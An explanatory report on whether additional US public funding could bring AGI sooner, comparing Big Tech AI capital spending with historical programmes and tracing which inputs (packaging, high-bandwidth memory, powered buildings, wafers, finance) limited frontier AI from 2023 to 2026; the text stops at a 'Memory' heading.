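# Whether extra state money can speed AGI when chips, power and talent are scarce

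## The question, and the sums public and private money put into AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A few companies are trying to build one. Since 2024, several advisers and writers in the United States have urged or predicted a federal effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. It is hard to say whether that money would bring AGI any sooner. As a share of the economy, the combined annual spending of four technology companies is already three to six times that of either programme at its peak, and the industry still cannot get all the chips, memory, electricity and researchers it wants.

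The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of economic relations with China. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) start from that recommendation and estimate how much computing power such a project could muster. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) also propose a very large programme, but they would model it on Apollo, as a civilian, public effort covering energy supply, shared data, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. Much of the money would go towards spreading AI through the economy, so the programme could achieve its aims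 without much changing when AGI arrives.

### Terms, with an oven

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the few developers able to build them. Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP. Berg and Ho put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 3 (early 2025) at around 4 × 10²⁶, nearly twenty times as much.

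The marginal public dollar is one more dollar of government spending on top of what everybody already spends. The first hundred billion dollars that companies put into AI data centres may have bought a lot of progress, but that is little evidence of what the next hundred billion would buy.

Suppose a home baker has enough flour for twenty loaves but only one oven, which holds four. A relative who wants more bread gives her money for flour. She bakes as many loaves as before, because the oven is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output so that more of any other input gains little. Money for a second oven would help, but the shop needs six weeks to deliver it. Those six weeks are the lead time between ordering something and having it in use. While she waits, she can pay her neighbour for the use of his oven, but he then has less bread and the street as a whole has the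 same number of loaves. When the second oven arrives, the kitchen wiring may not be able to run both at once, in which case the binding constraint has moved from ovens to electricity.

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price rise increases the quantity supplied by 5%, so buyers together spend about 15.5% more to get 5% more of the good. With an elasticity of zero, they spend more and get nothing extra. Elasticity depends heavily on how long suppliers have to respond. Nobody can build a chip factory in a month, whatever the price, but a high price can lead companies to build several over five years.

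### How large the sums are

Most of the private money is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and factories. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capex at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. In January 2026 the four planned to spend a little over $640 billion that year. By July the total was $720–745 billion. At the end of October it was $720–740 billion, after Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

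That total includes some spending unrelated to AI, because Amazon also builds things other than data centres. Its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for the company in the third quarter. The total also leaves out AI spending by companies other than the four. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned $88.1 billion of investment for 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

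Congress's main subsidy for chip-making is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which appropriated $52.7 billion over five years, including $39 billion for incentives to build and equip factories. The closest thing the US has to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. Its money goes mostly to using AI in scientific research, though some compared it to the Manhattan Project when it launched. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, counts 278 projects under that commitment, or about $18 million each.

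The sources disagree a little about the two historical programmes. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year and NASA at 0.8% at the height of Apollo, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion in the economy of 2025. Chessen and Martell give roughly 0.4% a year for both, or $100 billion. Part of the gap is probably because Berg and Ho use NASA's whole budget in its peak year, while Chessen and Martell use a more typical year of the Apollo programme. The table uses the peak figures, which better support the case for a large public project.

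| Item | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, planned capex for 2026 | about $220 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet, planned capex for 2026 | $195–205 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft, planned capex for 2026 | about $170 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Meta, planned capex for 2026 | $135–145 billion | Fitzgerald |
| The four together | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| NASA at Apollo's peak, one year, same share of GDP in 2025 | about $244 billion | Berg and Ho |
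| Manhattan Project at its peak, one year, same share of GDP in 2025 | about $122 billion | Berg and Ho |
| CHIPS Act appropriation, over five years | $52.7 billion | the Act |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | over $5 billion | FedScoop |
| Genesis Mission, Senate committee's draft ceiling for fiscal 2027 | about $0.47 billion | FedScoop |

At $730 billion a year, the four companies spend about $2 billion a day. The federal commitment to Genesis equals two and a half days of that spending, and the entire CHIPS Act appropriation equals less than four weeks. A new Manhattan Project at its peak rate would be a large addition, but it would raise what the four already spend by only about a sixth.

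Private money has limits too, and they became more visible in the autumn of 2026. Free cash flow is what a company has left after paying its running costs and its investments. On Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year before, and in the latest quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes record borrowing, sales of new shares and investors who are losing patience. A public dollar would make much more difference than it does now if capital markets closed to these firms, because it would replace missing private money, but those markets have not closed. Alphabet and Amazon both told investors to expect significantly higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars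 is likely.

### What Washington has funded since October 2026

Neither Congress nor the White House appears to have funded a project to build frontier AI between October and early December 2026. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers turned the request down. The Senate committee's draft included about $468 million for work on the Genesis Mission across three offices. By late November Congress had not passed the year's appropriations, and a stopgap law was funding the department until 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that funding limits its impact.

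Industry has been giving to the government's project, the reverse of what "public funding for AI" suggests. In October eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to Genesis, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* adds that it was unclear how anyone would set this capacity aside for scientists while demand and prices for computing were so high. If the computing comes from existing data centres, the pledge moves capacity between users without adding any.

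The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, is a task force with 120 days to write a report on AI risks, security and standards, not a construction project, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its talks with AI companies around the start of December concerned auditors and an oversight board, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The active topics in Congress were chip exports to China, investigations and safety bills, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The Senate also voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change federal permitting rules, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That bill could matter to anyone building a data centre, but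 it does not appropriate money for AI.

### From a dollar to an earlier date

For a public dollar to bring AGI closer, it has to pass through four steps:

dollar → net new spending → more inputs → more compute or research → earlier AGI

Some of the money can be lost at each step. Suppose that $40 of a $100 appropriation replaces money that agencies or companies would have spent anyway, half of the remaining $60 goes on higher prices, and a third of what is left pays for computing unrelated to frontier AI. Only $20 then adds to frontier AI work. These fractions are invented, but real ones would multiply in the same way, so a few moderate losses can use up most of a large budget. The last step is to estimate how many months sooner the remaining money would bring AGI, which is also uncertain.

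Genesis is an example of the first loss. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that in July 2026, as the administration promoted its $5 billion commitment, the White House science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. An agency that shifts money into AI from other research raises spending on AI but reduces it in another field, and some of the relabelled projects may already have involved AI.

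Microsoft had trouble with the second step, turning spending into inputs. It had told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capital spending in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers of rented computing power were late, according to Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* notes that a shortage of computing power had held back the company's cloud business for years, so weak demand doesn't explain the shortfall. This is decent evidence that lead times matter, but weaker evidence of a hard ceiling, because Microsoft cut its plan for the year by only about 3% and expects the missing capacity in the first half of 2027. New buyers also face a queue. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, and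 a government would probably have to wait behind such contracts or pay to get ahead of them.

The third step, from more chips to more frontier research, is not automatic. A government may give the chips to fusion scientists, and a company may use them to serve customers. Meta told investors in October that just running Muse, its AI app, takes a great deal of computing. On the fourth step, Berg and Ho point out that developers must do some things in sequence, such as small scaling experiments and trial runs before a very large training run, and these take time even when the hardware is available.

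### Three answers

One answer is that extra money can still speed up AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI-lab researcher, predicts in *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, with Congress appropriating trillions for chips and power and builders finishing a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time. He argues for the project mainly on grounds of security and who should control such a system, and more or less assumes that the money would produce the cluster quickly. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years, though they leave out the effect of so much extra demand on prices.

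Others would expect most of the extra money to go into higher prices because of physical limits. Earnings calls and news coverage offer plenty of support for this view, but few people argue it outright for AGI. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, explained on an earnings call that capacity was late, though she drew no general conclusion about public money, and her company plans to spend more. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* lists electricity shortages and local opposition among the obstacles to new data centres. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November 2026, by Crowell & Moring's count, and a larger federal budget would not repeal them.

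The third answer is that the state's other powers matter more than its budget. A government can require a supplier to serve one customer before others, pool computing that rival companies now hold separately, or change the rules on permits. Berg and Ho partly support this themselves, since they think pooling alone would gain about a year. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also lend it support, from the opposite political direction, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. They oppose the permitting bill, which by their account has passed the Senate and gone to the House, because they think it would give AI companies substantial help without openly pledging any taxpayers' money.

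## Which inputs limited frontier AI from 2023 to 2026

The shortage limiting frontier AI has changed about once a year since 2023. Developers first struggled to get finished chips of any kind. Then TSMC could not package enough of them, then memory ran short, and by late 2025 Microsoft had chips that it could not plug in. A government relying on year-old information can easily fund the wrong input and get little for its money.

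### Signs that an input binds

Four signs are more useful for identifying the binding constraint than companies' complaints, since companies complain about most of their supplies: suppliers have sold everything they can make for months or years ahead; they ration the input among customers instead of selling to whoever pays most; its price stays far above the cost of making it; and other inputs sit idle because this one is missing.

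Idle inputs are usually the best evidence of which input was limiting, because full order books and high prices can have other causes. Buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need, so some of the demand in order books may later disappear. A supplier with no serious competitor can charge well above cost even when nothing is scarce. Idle stock can also have other causes. Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, citing Reuters, thinks it was probably waiting for permission to sell them in China.

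How AI companies can get more of an input also depends on how much of the supply they already use. If they use a tenth of it, they can outbid other buyers, but if they use nearly all of it, they can get more only when suppliers make more.

### What goes into an AI chip

Making a modern AI chip requires three scarce parts or steps. The first is the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. TSMC makes most of them on 12-inch silicon wafers and then cuts each wafer into dozens of dies. The newest manufacturing processes have names such as 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The industry calls wafers from these processes leading-edge logic.

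High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the logic dies and supply them with data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the logic. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places both side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which connects them with shorter, denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Each chip design needs logic, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so extra memory is no use without the packaging capacity to match.

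The best public figures on who uses these inputs come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), published in May. They cover the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. No company publishes such numbers, so Epoch works backwards from estimated chip sales to the components those chips must have used. For packaging the calculation is:

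CoWoS wafers used = chips made ÷ (chips per CoWoS wafer × share of chips that survive packaging)

Epoch makes similar calculations for logic and memory. Because components go into a chip before it is sold, Epoch dates logic use to about ten weeks before a chip's sale, and memory and packaging use to about eight weeks before. It also adds chips that were still in inventory and chips that were unsold because of export rules.

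The estimate also requires figures for total supply. In the last quarter of 2025, for instance, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which at about $20,000 each comes to about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity, so the world total was about 445,000. For memory, Epoch relies on Micron's statements that the HBM market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch takes analysts' year-end figures and draws a straight line between them.

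Many of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a range, runs the calculation 10,000 times with random draws from the ranges, and reports the median and a 90% interval. It trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones, and the annual totals agree fairly well with estimates from JP Morgan, TrendForce and others.

Epoch measures the supply of memory and logic by what suppliers sold, so its shares show who bought the output but not whether the factories could have made more. The tests above need other evidence for that. For packaging, Epoch uses estimated capacity, so its figures would include any spare capacity, mixed with use by designers it doesn't track and with errors in the model.

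### Packaging, then memory

The first shortage was of finished chips, especially Nvidia's H100. Fortune (2023) reported in November that Nvidia was struggling to meet demand from buyers such as Elon Musk. The cause of the shortage is less certain because Epoch's quarterly data start in 2024, but packaging is a good candidate. TSMC could package only 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and raised that to 35,000–40,000 within a year, which it probably would not have done if it already had spare packaging capacity.

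The evidence that packaging was a limiting input is much stronger a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025. Stocks of chips packaged with an older type of CoWoS built up in mid-2025, but the type that Nvidia's new Blackwell chips needed remained in short supply.

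By then memory had become the harder problem. The four designers bought about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and about 90% in 2025, reaching 97% in the final quarter. Their share rose partly because newer chips carry far more HBM: 80 gigabytes on an H100, 141 on an H200 and 288 on a B300. Nvidia's own purchases nearly tripled while the HBM market roughly doubled. Chinese buyers also dropped out because the United States restricted sales to them in December 2024.

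Memory fits the tests for a limiting input well. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all they could make in 2025, and customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. Buyers make such offers when they can't get larger deliveries that year just by paying more. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

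The two most extreme quarterly figures are also among the least certain. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated use of packaging was so close to capacity that in many simulation runs it exceeded the supply. The 97% figure for memory in the last quarter of 2025 depends heavily on how Epoch assigned Nvidia's year-end inventory to earlier months. The conclusion that the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory doesn't depend on either quarter alone, since the annual HBM share rose by 24 percentage points and packaging capacity grew by about 70% during 2025.

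AI chip designers had more room to increase their supply of leading-edge logic than of memory. TSMC's factories were busy, but AI chips took only about a tenth of the wafers, and Apple alone probably used more of the 3-nanometre family than all four AI designers combined. If AI takes 11% of the wafers, its designers could double their supply by winning about an eighth of what everyone else buys. With 90% of the memory, they could outbid every other customer and still get only 11% more. Extra money for wafers in 2025 could therefore have moved production from phones to AI chips, but the additional logic dies would have had to wait for memory.

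Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' shares differ slightly. A separate Epoch analysis finds that they took over 90% of packaging and about 12% of logic in 2025. The method notes for the component data give 87% and about 10%, while the May announcement gives 80–85% of packaging after the shortage eased and about 11% of logic over two years. Most of the differences come from the periods covered and the methods used. The 80–85% figure covers only the later part of 2025. The 90% figure compares a year's chips with packaging capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, which includes more of the tightest months and misses the end of 2025, when capacity was largest. The analyses also treat inventory and delays differently. On all of these figures, AI companies had little room to outbid others for packaging or memory, but a lot of room in logic.

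Memory supply grew very fast, but it still limited the industry because demand was growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory can feed data to the chips) of all AI chips shipped has been growing 4.0–4.5-fold a year.

### Wafers and powered buildings

Memory was still scarce in 2026. In May, Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027, with all three makers effectively sold out. But in October Hock Tan, the head of the chip company Broadcom, thought it might end within a year, according to *英特爾與博通執行長示警 融資恐成AI發展最大瓶頸* in the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

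The supply of logic chips was also tightening. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves from the 5-nanometre family to 3-nanometre wafers, for which AI companies compete more directly with the makers of the newest phones. Epoch therefore expected leading-edge wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. In October Tan suggested that the wafer shortage might ease in 2028 or 2029, so he evidently thought there already was one. The evidence is weaker than it is for memory in 2025, because it consists of a forecast and the remarks of one supplier, who did not single out 3-nanometre wafers.

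The other shortage was of buildings ready to receive chips. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can’t plug in", as Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) reported. He was short of these buildings, which he called warm shells. TechRadar also quotes him as saying that chip supply was not his problem.

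Epoch's data show AI companies buying almost every stack of memory in the same months. Both findings can be right, because companies run into different limits. The world could not make more AI chips without more memory, but Microsoft had already secured its share of the chips and lacked places to run them. Because Epoch counts chips when they ship, its figures overstate the computing in use whenever buildings are late. More money for chips would have helped Microsoft little at that moment, while a developer with an empty, powered hall could have used more chips immediately.

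Microsoft kept reporting shortages after that, though the cause is harder to identify. MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that in April 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that demand still exceeded capacity, and that management expected this to last through the year. The company had added another gigawatt of data-centre capacity in a single quarter, opened a large site in Wisconsin six weeks early and cut the time from a chip's delivery to its first use by nearly 20% in its largest regions. By July it was rationing computing capacity because it had too little for both its Azure cloud customers and its own products such as Copilot, according to The Next Web.

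A shortage of powered buildings may also have delayed Microsoft's rented computing in the third quarter, but Hood gave no reason for the delays in the remarks that Mint reports. Microsoft was still adding its own data centres, with 24 that quarter and 31 the quarter before, by Martin's account. About three-quarters of its capital spending went on short-lived equipment such as memory chips and storage, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). So although Microsoft had trouble with buildings, it spent most of this money on the kind of hardware that has been scarce.

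### Whether money was ever the limit

The finances of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are the best example of evidence that might suggest money was never a limit. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). At the time, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, so the cash would have covered more than seven years at that rate.

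The $131 billion cash pile looks smaller next to Anthropic's orders for computing capacity, which it places 12–18 months ahead. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of these contracts at roughly $800 billion. The five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, enough to use up the cash in about 15 months. A developer needs finance, or at least its suppliers' confidence, when it signs such a contract. Anthropic's computing capacity in 2026 thus depended on what it could afford to order in 2025, and trouble raising money in late 2026 might not affect a developer's capacity until 2027 or 2028.

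Money can sometimes get a company more computing power without the wait for new chips. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic made or amended several agreements to rent computing from SpaceXAI, the developer of the rival Grok models. The agreements run into 2029 and are worth up to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to have all the capacity by December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once it has all the capacity, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, roughly twice what it spent each month on all its computing in the first half of 2026. The industry as a whole gains only to the extent that the chips would otherwise have been idle.

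OpenAI is the main case on the other side. It told investors in February 2026 that computing would cost it around $600 billion, and its July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In September it set out to raise $30 billion, but it secured about $11 billion and cut the target to $20 billion, according to Ma (2026) in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*. At the start of December it was still struggling to close the smaller round, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, while Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by going public.

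OpenAI expected to use up about $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from roughly $8 billion in 2025, and was considering borrowing, according to the Israeli site ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה": OpenAI שורפת מיליארדים ומתקשה לגייס כסף* (2026). It has no credit rating, which may make loans more expensive. Its suppliers had also become more careful. Nvidia had proposed to guarantee up to $250 billion in financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, which would reassure lenders, but in August it cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*.

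These are signs of a company with less room to spend, but they don't show that a frontier developer got less computing because it lacked finance. A smaller guarantee need not mean a smaller data centre, and OpenAI's planned computing went up between February and July. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it cancelled or delayed a large order because it could not pay. Smaller firms are more exposed to a lack of finance. 李 reports in *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本* that Firmus Grid, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, withdrew its plan to sell shares in October.

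Ma lists $40 billion of debt for SpaceX, $25 billion of debt for Microsoft, a plan by Meta to sell $95 billion of shares and a plan by Oracle to raise $20 billion from shares and bonds. These deals and plans, all reported in one autumn, total $180 billion. A large European bank was approaching the limit of what it could lend to technology companies, and the rating agency S&P Global changed its outlook on Meta's credit from stable to negative. Meta argued in a filing that it should raise money before other companies used up what was available.

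Lenders have reason to hesitate, because the research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments and will get at most $3.6 trillion from AI. In October Tan went further than most and called capital the biggest constraint ahead, as Yong reports in *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. Tan sells AI chips, so he has some interest in telling customers that chip shortages are passing. Bank of America's analysts were less gloomy and thought capital was still ample for companies with good credit ratings.

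Tan's own forecast suggests that the shortage of money had not yet replaced the physical shortages. He expected demand for computing to exceed supply until 2029 or 2030. While demand exceeds supply, a developer that cannot pay loses its place to one that can, and the factories sell the same number of chips. A public loan to OpenAI in late 2026 would therefore have mostly changed who got the chips. It would have increased the number of chips sold if some had been going unsold or suppliers had been cancelling new factories, but there was little sign of either by early December.

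### The binding inputs by date

| Period | Input that most likely bound | Main evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Finished AI chips, probably because of packaging | Nvidia could not meet demand, and TSMC more than doubled packaging capacity in 2024 | Fortune; Epoch AI |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Advanced packaging | Four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity | Epoch AI |
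| Rest of 2025 | High-bandwidth memory | AI took about 90% of the year's supply, and customers offered to fund new production lines | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025, at Microsoft | Powered buildings | Chips in stock with nowhere to plug them in | TechRadar; Redmond Magazine |
| 2026 | High-bandwidth memory, with leading-edge wafers tightening | Makers effectively sold out, and Broadcom's chief expected wafers to stay short until 2028 or 2029 | Epoch AI; 聯合新聞網 |
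| Autumn 2026, for weaker borrowers | Finance | OpenAI cut its fundraising target by a third, and Firmus withdrew its share sale | Ma; 李 |

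## How fast the supply of advanced chips and memory can grow

On current estimates, TSMC's advanced packaging capacity will have grown about ninefold in the three years to the end of 2026. The supply of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, has grown much more slowly. DRAM makers shipped only about 4% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, even though the average price rose by about a fifth. HBM, the memory used in AI chips, is stacked DRAM made in the same factories. Companies can add packaging lines fairly cheaply, but a large increase in memory or leading-edge logic needs new plants, whose most important machines come from a single supplier.

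### Building a chip factory

A new chip factory, or fab, first needs a site with permits, a large power connection and plenty of very pure water. Getting these can take a few months in an existing science park and years elsewhere. Builders then put up the shell, usually in about a year, on foundations stiff enough to keep vibration away from the machines. Inside, they fit out the clean room, where fans and filters remove nearly all dust because one particle can ruin a chip. This usually takes another six to twelve months and partly overlaps with work on the shell.

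The lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers with light, are harder to get. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each costs more than $150 million, according to equipment vendors cited by TrendForce. ASML sold roughly 40 to 55 a year between 2021 and 2024. A large fab can need a dozen or more, so a year's output equips only a handful of fabs. Chip-makers order the machines a year or more ahead, often before the building is ready.

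ASML cannot expand quickly either. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (July 2026), an analyst mentioned that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. Until then, a buyer who pays extra for an early machine mostly gets one that another chip-maker would have had.

Once the machines arrive, engineers install them and then qualify the line, running test wafers until enough of the dies work and customers accept them. TSMC's second fab in Arizona gives an idea of how long these two steps take. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language call transcript, TSMC was installing machines in the finished building in October 2026 and planned volume production for the third quarter of 2027, roughly nine to eleven months later.

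Even then, the fab produces little at first, because output takes time to ramp up. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. It brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, against 33% for the older 3-nanometre process. Even a line that worked perfectly from its first day would deliver nothing for about three months, because a leading-edge wafer takes that long to go through the fab.

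A new fab usually takes two to four years from the decision to build it to full output. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, gives a figure of five to seven years, but he includes the time to develop a new manufacturing process. A government faces the shorter wait if it wants more chips of a kind that TSMC already makes. It probably faces the longer one if it wants a new domestic company to match TSMC, and Wei told analysts that there are no shortcuts.

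### Packaging

TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity has grown faster than almost anything else in the chip industry. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* gives the figures for 2023 to 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports institutional investors' estimate for 2026.

| Year | CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC | Growth between midpoints | Source |
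|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | Nenni |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times | Nenni |
| 2025 (estimate) | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | Nenni |
| 2026 (estimate) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times | TrendForce |

The 2025 figure may be a little high, since Epoch AI puts growth during that year at about 70%. But TSMC added far more packaging capacity than at least some close observers forecast for 2026. Nenni's list had 90,000–110,000 wafers a month, and DIGITIMES later expected only 88,000 by the end of the year. The newer estimate is 36–59% above the DIGITIMES forecast.

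Packaging can grow this quickly mainly because it needs no EUV machines, so each unit of capacity costs less and doesn't have to wait for ASML. TSMC's budget reflects the difference in cost. Of the $60–64 billion it planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, 70–80% was for advanced logic manufacturing and only 10–20% was for packaging, testing, mask-making and some other items combined. That is more than $40 billion for logic and at most about $13 billion for packaging and the items grouped with it.

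Other companies can also do some of the packaging. TrendForce reports an estimate that specialist assembly firms were adding capacity for 50,000–60,000 wafers a month. Wei welcomed a rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more logic wafers.

Demand has nevertheless kept up. In July Wei told analysts that tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth. Investors expected the gap between demand and supply to narrow from about 20% in June to 10% by the end of the year, but in October TSMC still could not meet demand, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). Packaging therefore limited at least some chip designers again in 2026, while memory was also short.

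The wafer counts also overstate growth in the number of AI chips, because the packages are getting bigger. TSMC already makes packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area. Fewer of these larger packages fit on a wafer, though each has more computing power.

### Leading-edge logic

On its October call, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44% but left its capital budget at $60–64 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The unchanged budget is weak evidence of reluctance to expand, because TSMC had already raised it from $52–56 billion in July, and a chipmaker can't order many more machines in October and receive them by December. Its finance chief said that equipment supplies were tight but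 that TSMC had arranged its needs with suppliers well in advance.

TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, twice the year's capital budget. It expects to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 alone average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs expecting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. A government grant would therefore go to a company that already has the money to build and plans to build much more.

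According to 张's transcript of the October call, Wei said TSMC was building nearly 20 projects, made up of 13 logic and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. The summary above the transcript gives nearly 25, but this is probably a mistake, since Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) and NOWnews also give nearly 20.

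Four of these plants will make 3-nanometre chips, the kind that Nvidia's Rubin generation needs. The first, in Tainan in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027. The Arizona plant follows in the third quarter, slightly ahead of its earlier schedule, and a plant in Japan should follow in 2028. (Focus Taiwan describes the Arizona plant as a 2-nanometre one, but the transcript lists it under 3-nanometre.)

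The fourth plant, also in Tainan, shows how quickly TSMC can move under good conditions. The company announced it in October 2026 and expects volume production in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months later. TSMC presumably already had the land and had done some of the preparation, and it knows how to run the process. The plant is also an exception to TSMC's usual practice of adding no more capacity to a process once it reaches the planned size.

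Some additions come even sooner because they don't require a new building. TSMC is converting machines in Taiwan from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production, moving work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, and getting more wafers out of existing fabs. These changes help within months, but each conversion removes some 5-nanometre capacity, which customers also use.

TSMC is also talking to Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-factory project, about using some of its capacity in Texas. A finished building would save the time needed to prepare a site and build the shell, but the EUV machines would still have to come from ASML. A government that pays for fab buildings would also still need ASML's machines.

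TSMC expects to more than double its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027. The process entered volume production only in late 2025, which suggests that the supply of logic chips can grow substantially within two or three years. But TSMC planned most of this growth years ahead, so it is weak evidence of how much more supply higher prices would bring. TSMC also avoids sudden large price rises and divides its wafers among customers, so its prices are a poor guide to how scarce wafers are.

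### Memory

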